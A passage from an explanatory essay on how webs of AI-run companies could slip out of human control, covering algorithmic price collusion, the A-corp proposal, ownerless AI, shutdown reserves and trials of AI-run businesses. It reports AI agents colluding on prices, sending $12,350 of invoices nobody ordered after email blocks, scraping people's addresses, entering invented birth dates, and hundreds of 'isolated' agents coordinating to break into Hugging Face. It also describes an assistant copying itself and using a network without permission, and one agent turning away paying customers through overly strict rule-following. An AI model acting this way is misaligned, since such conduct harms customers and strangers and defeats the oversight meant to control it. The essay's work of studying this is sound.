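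Machines could check other machines instead, but according to the paper, this creates false confidence when the checkers share blind spots. Three checkers that each miss one fault in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but three copies of the same model might all miss the same one in ten.

Random inspection would help even if there were far too many deals to check them all. If one deal in a thousand has a certain fault, an inspector who examines 1,000 deals chosen at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one example, whether the web makes a million deals a day or a billion. If she examines 1,000 every day, the chance is over 99% after five days. But she has to be able to recognise the fault. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that this kind of expertise will become rarer, because automation removes the junior jobs in which people acquire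 it, and senior experts record their knowledge in a form that is used to train their automated replacements. Regulators would then have fewer experts to recruit. The paper proposes remedies including simulated practice for people who can no longer learn on the job, and public funding for checking tools and reliable data.

Regulators could learn a lot without understanding individual decisions. Critch and Russell suggest that companies report their use of computing and communications, as they already report their use of money and controlled substances. They also want an institution that watches the "algorithmic economy" as a whole and regularly assesses whether people could still redirect it or shut it down.

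In one respect, a production web would be easier to follow than a stock market, because steelworks and power lines are hard to hide. An inspector could add up how much steel, land and electricity went into things people use, even if she had no idea why a mill chose a particular supplier. If the amount kept falling, she would know the companies were serving people less. But she couldn't tell from the totals whether a company that still supplied people generously would stop once it could do so without harming itself.

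### Harm without an agreement

An inspector may find harm without finding anyone who broke the law. Competition law already faces this problem. It generally forbids companies to agree on prices, but pricing software can keep prices high without any agreement. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple algorithms can raise prices. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose where both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

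Language models can do the same without being trained for the task. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. In 21 runs with each of two prompts, prices typically ended up above the competitive level under both.

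One prompt included repeated statements that profit mattered most, while the other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given the first prompt set higher prices and earned nearly as much profit as a monopoly would. Neither wording would look suspicious to an inspector. To find out why the prices differed, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulations from earlier points and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, after which the agent set substantially higher prices. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

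Lee's experiment used four firms, which should make high prices harder to sustain. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist would have charged 2.05. If all four firms charged 2.05, each would earn 0.20 per period. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others held theirs would earn 0.34 and leave them with 0.08 each. Some models still kept prices high for most of the 200 periods. The table gives the results for each developer's cheapest model when it ran all four firms.

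| Model running all four firms | Extra profit captured, as a share of what a monopoly would add |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level |

Mixing the models didn't reliably bring prices down. Markets that included Gemini tended to have higher prices, because Gemini's prices started high and stayed high, but the Claude and DeepSeek firms priced slightly below it and took more of the profit. A law that punished the company that raised prices would therefore miss the companies that gained most.

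The way a company sets up its model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested markets with identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw the full record of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Other agents saw only summaries of their own profits and periodically set the probability of charging each price. When these agents faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine the whole setup, because the prompt and the model don't determine the result. Restricting what pricing software can see might therefore help, though some markets with both kinds of agent still had high prices.

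These laboratory markets may exaggerate the problem. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because an impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting its rivals today. Real companies probably differ from one another in more ways than the agents in most experiments do.

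The most useful result for regulators comes from *Institutional AI* (2026), which compared ways to stop agents from dividing a market between them. Telling the agents in their prompts not to collude didn't work, but a set of public rules reduced collusion. These rules were enforced from outside while the agents were running, with a log that nobody could alter. Lee reports 90 simulations under each arrangement.

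American authorities are applying existing law to pricing software where they can. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has proposed a settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, which sells software for setting rents. A Justice Department official has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But RealPage's customers are landlords who chose to use a common tool, so investigators had contracts and people to examine, while the agents in the experiments left no comparable evidence.

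The experiments are relevant because separate systems harmed outsiders without sending each other a message that anyone could intercept, which is how Critch expects a production web to do harm. However, high prices within a production web would matter little to people who bought nothing from it, and keeping prices up in a market with four sellers is a much smaller harm than using up a country's farmland. Environmental law already addresses part of the problem, because a limit on the water a mill may draw applies regardless of the purpose of the mill's software or whether the mill conspired with anyone.

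### Who answers for a company run by software

Somebody still has to obey the limit or be held responsible for breaking it. *How to Count AIs* illustrates the difficulty of identifying who is responsible with the example of a householder who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which of them decided to use the network.

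The law currently lets software manage a company much more readily than it lets software replace the company's members. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible, and Wyoming and Tennessee have passed laws recognising organisations that make decisions through an algorithm. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could set up an LLC, bind it by agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then leave it with no members. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, and scholars disagree about whether the founding agreement can override this. A founder might therefore be able to create a company with no human members, but its legal status would be doubtful.

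*How to Count AIs* proposes a new type of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or "A-corp", which AI systems would run but people would have to own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The owners' names would be on record, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was registered. The AI manager would hold a digital key and could issue limited permissions to other systems, such as permission to spend up to $100, or to read the accounts but not pay anyone. Banks and suppliers would check each permission against a public register, which should take a fraction of a second. After an accident, investigators could trace the permission back to the company and its owners.

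Companies that wanted to hide wouldn't volunteer for this, so the law would eventually have to require it. Any AI agent taking significant actions in public would need to belong to a registered A-corp, and businesses would have to check its registration before dealing with it, as banks check their customers' identities.

According to the paper, the arrangement would also influence the AI systems themselves. Whatever their goals, they need money and computing power to pursue them, and a fine would reduce both. Managers would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Badly managed A-corps would lose their resources and disappear.

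By default, the owners would risk only what they had invested. If an A-corp with $1 million in assets poisoned a river and caused $50 million of damage, the victims might recover 2% of their losses. Courts can sometimes make owners pay the rest, for example if the owners gave the company far too little capital for its risks. A regulator could also require insurance before the A-corp opened its first mine.

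The paper acknowledges the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth and speed up people's loss of power. It replies that without A-corps, the profits of automation might well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, perhaps with less economic harm than when they tax people, because an AI system may not respond to a tax by working less. People could also vote to restrict what A-corps do. The paper adds that AI systems with a lawful way to gain resources would have less reason to break the law, and that A-corps that profited from trade would have an interest in stopping any that turned against the legal order.

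The reply is persuasive when A-corps are compared with unregistered agents, which a government could neither tax nor find. It is a weaker answer to gradual disempowerment, because it assumes that the state will go on taxing and regulating on people's behalf, which Kulveit and his co-authors doubt. If competition works as the paper describes, and the A-corps that look after their resources best survive, it will favour companies that pay out as little as they can. The paper also suggests that owners might find it worthwhile to let a successful AI manager spend some of the company's assets on its own goals. Part of the wealth would then serve no human purpose, even though a person's name was still on the register.

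### Companies without owners and payments without banks

A program could also end up with no owner on any register. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes an automated tax-preparation service whose owner nobody can identify. Because the authorities have nobody to tax, the service can charge less than competitors that pay tax. If customers don't care who owns it, it gradually takes over the market. People would then have a reason to give up ownership of their AI systems on paper while still benefiting from them.

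*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* proposes applying old principles of property law to ownerless AI programs. If such a program runs on a server that one person or company uses exclusively, it would belong to that user. If it runs on a large cloud service, it would belong to whoever first gained access and took control of it. If taking control would cost more than the program was worth, the government or a charity could offer a reward.

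These rules would give the tax authorities someone to pursue, but they wouldn't necessarily change what the program did. Someone who captured an automated ore trader would probably keep it trading, because its trading made it worth capturing. The rules also matter less for heavy industry than for software, because a mine can't move to another server and most countries keep a record of who owns the land.

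Ownerless companies would need a way to pay each other. In Critch's 2021 story, the companies adopt digital currencies, and auditors lose track of their transactions. But Bitcoin, the best-known digital currency, keeps a permanent public record of every payment, including the amount, the approximate time and the addresses involved, which work like account numbers. The record doesn't show who controls an address or what the payment was for. After the American company Colonial Pipeline paid hackers 75 bitcoins in 2021, the FBI traced the payment and recovered about 64 of them within a month or so. Some other digital currencies, such as Monero, also hide the amounts and addresses.

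Investigators often learn who controls an address when the owner converts digital currency to ordinary money, because many exchanges have to check their customers' identities. Companies in a production web would rarely need to convert theirs, since a steel mill paid in digital currency could spend it on ore and electricity. The currency might circulate for years without passing through an exchange, and auditors could see millions of payments without knowing which companies had made them. The register of A-corps would fill this gap if every payment had to carry a company's certificate, but only in countries that enforced the rule.

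### Countries that compete for the companies

If only some countries enforced such rules, companies could move to the others. In Critch's version where banks adapt, countries relax their rules one after another for this reason. Something similar has happened with corporate taxes, whose average rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to less than 25% by 2021, partly because governments wanted to attract or keep investment.

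In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that multinational groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue would pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. If a group earns €100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, its home country can collect the missing €10, and if the home country doesn't, other countries can. The group therefore gains little by moving its profits, and the low-tax country has a reason to collect the extra €10 itself. This means the agreement can survive even if some countries don't cooperate.

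Keeping the largest economy in the agreement has been harder. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began to apply the minimum tax in 2024, but the United States refused to adopt it. In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups based in the United States from the taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their own borders. These groups can still owe the minimum tax to a country where they operate, if that country has adopted its own version. The agreement has survived, but with a large exception for American groups, which include many of the leading AI companies.

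Safety rules would be harder to enforce in this way. One country can collect the tax that another has failed to charge, but it can't easily inspect a mine on the other's territory. It could refuse to import goods from uninspected companies, or charge them whatever they had saved by avoiding inspection. The European Union has begun to do something similar with the carbon emitted from making imported steel. Such measures would work well on a web that sold large amounts to people, but would have little effect on one that sold only to itself. Countries could therefore use access to their customers as leverage only while the companies still needed those customers.

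Controlling something the web couldn't make might work for longer. A few countries could slow companies everywhere by refusing to supply advanced chips to any company that rejected inspection, until the web could make its own chips.

### Shutting down a web that feeds people

A government that could find the companies and give them orders might still be afraid to stop them, even if they didn't resist. If a city depended on automated farms, trucks and power stations for all its food, a complete shutdown would empty the shops within days.

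How long people could hold out depends on what they had stored and what they could still produce themselves. Let *r* be the smallest ration they could live on and *h* the amount that human-run farms already produce, both as fractions of normal consumption. If it takes *T* months to raise production steadily from *h* to *r*, the necessary stores, in months of normal consumption, are

$$S = \frac{(r-h)\,T}{2}$$

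If people were rationed to 70% of normal food consumption, and human-run farms supplied 20% and took two years to expand enough to meet the ration, people would need six months of stored food. If no such farms existed and building up production took four years, they would need almost 17 months. World grain stocks currently equal about 30% of a year's use, or less than four months.

A reserve of human-run farms would need land, seed and people who farmed for a living, because skills fade without practice. Its tractors and pumps would have to work without the web's software, and it would need its own supply of fuel and spare parts. Somebody would also have to test it regularly by disconnecting it from everything else. Governments will sometimes pay for a backup they hope never to use. Finland keeps several months of grain in case of a crisis, and in 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching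 officers to navigate by the stars in case satellite navigation failed. Both backups are far smaller than the farm reserve would need to be.

The reserve would always lose money in ordinary competition. If its food cost five times as much as the web's and it supplied a fifth of what people ate, the country's food bill would rise by 80%. That would be a heavy burden today, but in a rich automated economy where people spent only 2% of their income on food, the increase would take another 1.6% of their income. The reserve would be useful even if nobody ever shut the web down, because it would make the threat of a shutdown believable.

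A government could stop the web's growth without stopping its deliveries, so the choice may be less stark than Critch and Russell's ending makes it look. In the earlier example, in which people buy 160 of the economy's 1,000 units, regulators could forbid new mines and data centres but let production of those 160 units continue. They would have to allow enough repairs to keep the farms and power stations running, so they would need to know which factories those depended on. Companies might respond by threatening to cut off deliveries. A partial stop would still put far fewer lives at risk than switching everything off, and a government could order one long before the situation became desperate.

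### How open an agent market should be

People could keep control more easily if they decided in advance how closely automated markets could connect with the rest of the economy. Tomašev and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, call a set of markets in which AI agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy". Its permeability is how much it and the outside economy can affect each other. They expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design something else.

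The main argument for a barrier is that it limits contagion. If an agent market lost 60% of its value, a pension fund with 50% of its money there would lose 30% of its total, while a fund with 5% there would lose 3%. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency, with some human oversight of the points where it can be exchanged for ordinary money. A panic among the agents would then have to pass through exchange points that people controlled.

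According to the paper, a fully sealed market "would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to do anything of value. If the sealed market included mines, factories and power stations, it could be harmful, because regulators would have built a production web while trying to protect people from the agent economy.

Regulators can resolve this difficulty by treating different kinds of connection separately. A sealed market in which software agents trade data still runs on chips and electricity from outside, so people can turn it off. It becomes dangerous as it gains control of its own physical supplies. Regulators could therefore be strict about letting agent-run companies own power stations, chip factories and mines, and much more relaxed about letting them sell to people.

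Limits on taking money out of the market also work better as a percentage of its value than as a fixed amount. Suppose an agent market worth 1,000 earns 20% a year, and regulators allow only 50 a year to leave it. After ten years, people have received 500, while the market has grown to about 4,900. The limit protects them from a crash, but it also locks up most of their wealth. If the limit were instead 0.5% of the market's value per day, only about 2.5% could leave in a working week during a panic, which would give people time to respond. In calm conditions, owners could withdraw a whole year's earnings in about 40 working days.

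People also need some way to influence what happens inside the web. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user the same amount of agent currency, which their AI assistants could use to bid for computing power, data and other shared resources. Requiring proof that each account belonged to a different person would stop bots from claiming a share. The currency would build human demand into the market from the start, so companies could earn money by providing what people wanted. A more capable assistant would probably bid better, so people would still be unequal, and those without an assistant would need another way to take part.

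No single company or country can decide how open the whole agent economy is to the ordinary economy. If one country slowed the exchange of agent money for ordinary money, traders could use a faster exchange elsewhere, just as companies have moved their profits to countries with lower taxes. But a government can decide who may buy a power station on its territory. If it waits until automated companies generate most of the electricity, it will have to take power stations away from companies that the country already depends on.

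## How close automated companies are to running without people

In late 2026, AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own) could build a website, advertise a product and take payment for it, but they rarely made money and depended on people for almost all physical work.

### Fifteen businesses and no profits

One of the most recent trials is *Make Me a Million-Bench* by Andon Labs, a company that lets AI models run real and simulated businesses to find out what goes wrong. Three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 of capital per business, and chose for themselves what to sell.

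Starting on 30 November 2026, AI agents ran 15 businesses for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start other agents to help. The agents couldn't send unsolicited messages, and they had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

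| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, but a business that did nothing would have beaten all 15. Astra's advertising came to just $65 for each business. It wouldn't agree to websites' terms for the companies it ran, and it applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

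Fable's results are more informative. It sold mainly energy-code reports for builders and same-day programmes for funerals. The funeral business had the highest revenue, $338, and the largest loss, $503. The problem was the cost of Google ads, which brought in all the customers. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710, so the five businesses together would have nearly broken even. But this leaves out the cost of filling the extra orders and of the computing power that ran the agents, which Andon Labs didn't publish.

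### Invoices for work that nobody ordered

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial with looser rules. Seven models each had $300, an unrestricted computer, a bank account and 72 hours. Their only instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

The agents earned no money apart from $5 that one of them paid itself, and their websites attracted 11 genuine visitors. They spent about $360 of their $2,100, while running the models cost Bottleneck Labs about $2,800.

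An agent based on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checked the code of public software projects, and it emailed free reports to their owners. When email providers blocked it, it switched to invoices, because the payment company Stripe emails those to customers itself. It sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to strangers who had ordered nothing. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". An agent based on Grok 4.5 sent $81 of invoices, and also collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from a forum and sent them advertisements. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after people complained, and cancelled the invoices.

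This is a small example of an aim that nobody limited, and it arose without competition between companies. People noticed quickly because the victims could write back and researchers were watching. The models also behaved differently. In the Andon Labs trial, Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, whereas Fable refused to.

Starting with an existing product didn't help much either. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which an agent took over an iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to make it grow. The agent spent $99.50 on 50 testers and gave them an incentive to pay for the app, so it was paying people to become customers. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, and finally made the app free. The app ended the trial with 66 users and no new revenue.

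### Shops that people help to run

Agents have done better with more time and more help. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply. Anthropic then switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, including one that always showed what it had paid for its stock. The shop opened branches in New York and London, and unprofitable weeks became rare.

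Procedures made one of the biggest differences. Anthropic told the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made its offers more expensive but more realistic. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and on some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

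People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and the agent had to check with a person before it bought anything.

AI agents now make a good profit in simulations, which require no physical work such as stacking shelves. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the site. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. By September 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, about 31 times its starting money. The top score had been rising by about $822 a month.

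The simulation doesn't test whether an agent can attract customers to a new website, the problem that the newer Astra failed to solve in the real trial. Simulated customers come to the machine on their own, and how much they buy depends on factors such as price, weather and the day of the week. The agent still has to find suppliers and bargain with them.

Andon Labs also has an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude and has managed a real shop in San Francisco since April 2026. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, while customers pick up a telephone to tell Luna what they want to buy. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which draws on articles in SFGate and *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that after five months the shop had $60,000 left of its original $100,000.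 Sales didn't come close to covering the cost of running the AI. A clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that had a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it.

Yet he called Luna a decent manager, and in August it fired an employee for lateness and for charging snacks to the shop's card. People still had to approve its decisions. The shop therefore resembles the start of Critch's original story, in which software takes over managers' work while people do the rest.

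### Three days, a year and the pace of improvement

Few people could start a profitable business in three days with $1,000, so the losses in the shortest trials are weak evidence about what the same agents would do in a year. The agents had no time to earn reviews or repeat customers, and little time to make mistakes that only appear after months, such as running out of cash because of a bad contract. With five businesses per model, a single large order could have changed the models' ranking.

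The models in a year-long trial would be out of date before it ended. METR, a research organisation, tests AI models to measure their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the pace continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, in a little under two years.

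METR's tasks are mostly software problems, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with answers that someone can check. Deciding what strangers will pay for is a different sort of problem. Companies also need more than a 50% success rate. If a month's business depended on 20 jobs all succeeding, an agent that succeeded at 90% of jobs would get through only 12% of months without a failure, and one that succeeded at 99% would get through 82%. Still, models are improving so quickly that the December results could be out of date by the middle of 2027.

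A production web would be more likely to grow out of existing firms, as it does in Critch's stories, than out of new ones that agents set up. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how that might happen. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked about six hours for every hour employees worked. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson, and junior jobs made up a smaller share of its technical hiring.

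The agents could have done more if people had been able to keep up. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees spent time building tools to monitor the agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicted this kind of shortage of people's time to review AI work. A company could relieve it by having people read less, much as the boards in Critch's example told their chief executives to hold fewer meetings. Anthropic sells the technology it was studying, so other firms may be well behind it. It still has human staff, owners and customers.

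### Agents that buy and sell

To form a web, automated companies must also trade with each other. Agents can already strike deals without supervision. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

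Anthropic also ran the market with a weaker model representing some of the people, without telling them. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger one did. If companies always had better agents than their customers and small shareholders, those people could lose a little on each transaction for years without noticing. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the gap might be larger among strangers with more at stake.

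Agents already make a huge number of very small payments outside experiments. Many use x402, a payment system that the digital currency company Coinbase introduced in 2025. When an agent requests data from a server, the server can reply with a "payment required" code, a price and an address. The agent's wallet then pays in digital dollars, and the server releases the data. Nobody has to open an account or approve the purchase.

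Chainalysis, a firm that analyses digital currency payments, counted more than 138 million agent payments on Coinbase's ledger, Base, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (FintecDaily, 2026) includes other ledgers and puts the total at more than 165 million payments, worth over $50 million, an amount the world economy produces in less than 20 seconds.

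About 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less. If that proportion holds on every ledger, the small payments total at most about $14 million, so most of the money moved in the larger payments.

The agents mostly bought information. The largest category was answers from AI models, at a few cents each, followed by data and web searches. Much of the money therefore goes to companies that people own and work for, and it comes from wallets that developers keep refilling. Hardly any of it could yet have gone to another automated company for steel or electricity.

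Trade between agents appears to be much smaller. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a website that tracks several payment systems, reports a total of $1.0 million settled between agents. It finds that 446 addresses make 87% of agent payments, and that about half of all paying addresses paid only once. It identifies the agent behind only 584 of nearly 40,000 paying addresses. Some of the traffic may come from developers testing their systems or from simple programs that repeat one purchase.

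### Why a thousand agents don't make a company

If a single agent can run a shop badly, a large team of them might be expected to run it well. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, explain why this doesn't follow. They separate competence, which is how well an agent does its tasks, from coordination, which is how well it works with others. In their main example, the output per worker of a firm with *m* workers is

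$$\frac{F}{m} = L\,e^{\phi m/(1+m)}\,(1+m)^{y-1}, \qquad \text{which is highest at} \qquad m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-y}-1$$

Here *L* is the team's competence, *y* is its average coordination, and *φ*, set at 1.75, measures the gain from dividing up the work. Competence raises output at every team size, but only coordination changes the best size.

| Coordination (*y*) | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
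| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.96 | About 43 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Human teams also benefit from their members' different strengths. In the model, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 when working alone, as does a writer with the opposite scores, because the weaker skill lowers the combined score so much. Together they average 5 at each task, which gives them a competence of 5. Copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses, so a human team can outperform an AI that is better than the average person.

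AI-only firms could displace human ones before AI coordination is perfect. In one of the paper's examples, AI is moderately good at both tasks and its coordination slowly improves. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero at once. This would give governments very little warning. In another example, AI improves at the tasks instead, and a mixed firm replaces its specialists gradually. If coordination passes 1, a single AI firm takes over any large enough market, which would look more like one giant company than a web.

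Imas and colleagues argue that AI models still coordinate poorly. They cite research from 2025 in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost information in handovers or didn't check the work properly. In other experiments, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Those studies tested models that are now old, but in September 2026 Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together, and said that agents trained as a team easily end up working separately.

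In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents set up a message board during a security test and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination because the agents acted on false beliefs and neglected their tasks. The example can also support the opposite conclusion, since hundreds of agents acted together without anyone having arranged it. Companies that wanted such agents to trade might need to redirect that ability more than create it.

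The model takes people's demand as given, so it can't show whether AI-only firms would keep selling to people. The paper presents its results as scenarios, not forecasts.

### Factories, mines and building sites

Physical production is further from running without people than office work is. Robots have built other robots at the Japanese company Fanuc since 2001, and some of its factories can run unattended for up to 30 days. In 2024 the phone maker Xiaomi opened a factory in Beijing that can make about 10 million phones a year on largely automated lines. But Fanuc still employs roughly 10,000 people, and Xiaomi's factory depends on outside suppliers for the processors in its phones.

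Such factories are also unusual. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work worldwide in 2024. Even in South Korea, which had the most robots per factory employee of any country in 2023, factories had about ten employees for every robot.

Mining has automated its most repetitive jobs first. In Western Australia, driverless trucks and trains carry Rio Tinto's iron ore while staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise them. Crews at the mines still repair the trucks and prepare the explosives. Construction has automated less, because every site is different and the work moves as the building goes up. The United States alone still has more than 8 million construction workers.

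In a modern chip factory, machines carry the silicon wafers from one step to the next and people rarely touch them, but building the factory and keeping it running still takes many people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. In 2023 it postponed the opening of its first Arizona factory by about a year because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment.

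In all these industries, machines have taken over steady production sooner than installation, repair and building. A factory can keep running for weeks without anyone doing those jobs, but a production web couldn't expand without them. The economy could therefore have many more dark factories and still depend on electricians and mechanics to grow.

### Signs that a loop was closing

Several existing statistics would change if a production web began to form, although each could also change for other reasons.

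| Measure | Recent value | Change that would suggest a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits as a share of US gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | A steep fall in every industry |
| Share of output that goes into investment | About one-fifth in the United States | A lasting rise, mostly for machines that make machines |
| Payments by AI agents through x402 | Over $50 million in all, by September 2026 | Large purchases of materials, energy and equipment |
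| Time a factory can run unattended | Up to about 30 days at Fanuc | Years, including repairs |

The International Business Times reported the pay figure in December 2026, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. According to the article, 2026 is on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. Restrepo's model would predict this at the start of full automation, but it is weak evidence that automation is the cause, because the share was nearly 60% around 1970 and much of the decline came before AI agents existed. Even a fall to 20% wouldn't show who was buying the output, since shareholders might be spending the difference.

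The share of sales that never reach a person would be a more direct measure, but it's difficult to calculate. In the United States, a little over two-fifths of all output goes to other businesses as inputs, and most of that ends up in something that people or governments buy. Investment figures come closer to measuring this, but a high number isn't alarming in itself. China has invested about 40% of its output for years, and much of the money has built flats and railways that people use. An economist would have to trace where each machine's output finally went.

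Counting the human work behind each product would show more clearly how dependent the companies still were. Take the earlier loop, in which a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 robots and a robot uses up 2 tonnes of steel and 0.1 robots. Suppose the mill has no workers, but people do 10 hours of work on each robot. If *s* and *r* are the total hours behind a tonne of steel and a robot, then

$$s = 0.2r, \qquad r = 10 + 2s + 0.1r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 20 \ \text{ and } \ s = 4$$

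Each tonne from the unstaffed mill still takes four hours of human work, all of it at the robot factory. Both totals would reach zero only if the robot factory needed no workers either. Economists can make the same calculation for a whole country from its input-output tables and employment records. They would need to add the people who build and repair the plants, because official statistics often count those workers in other industries.
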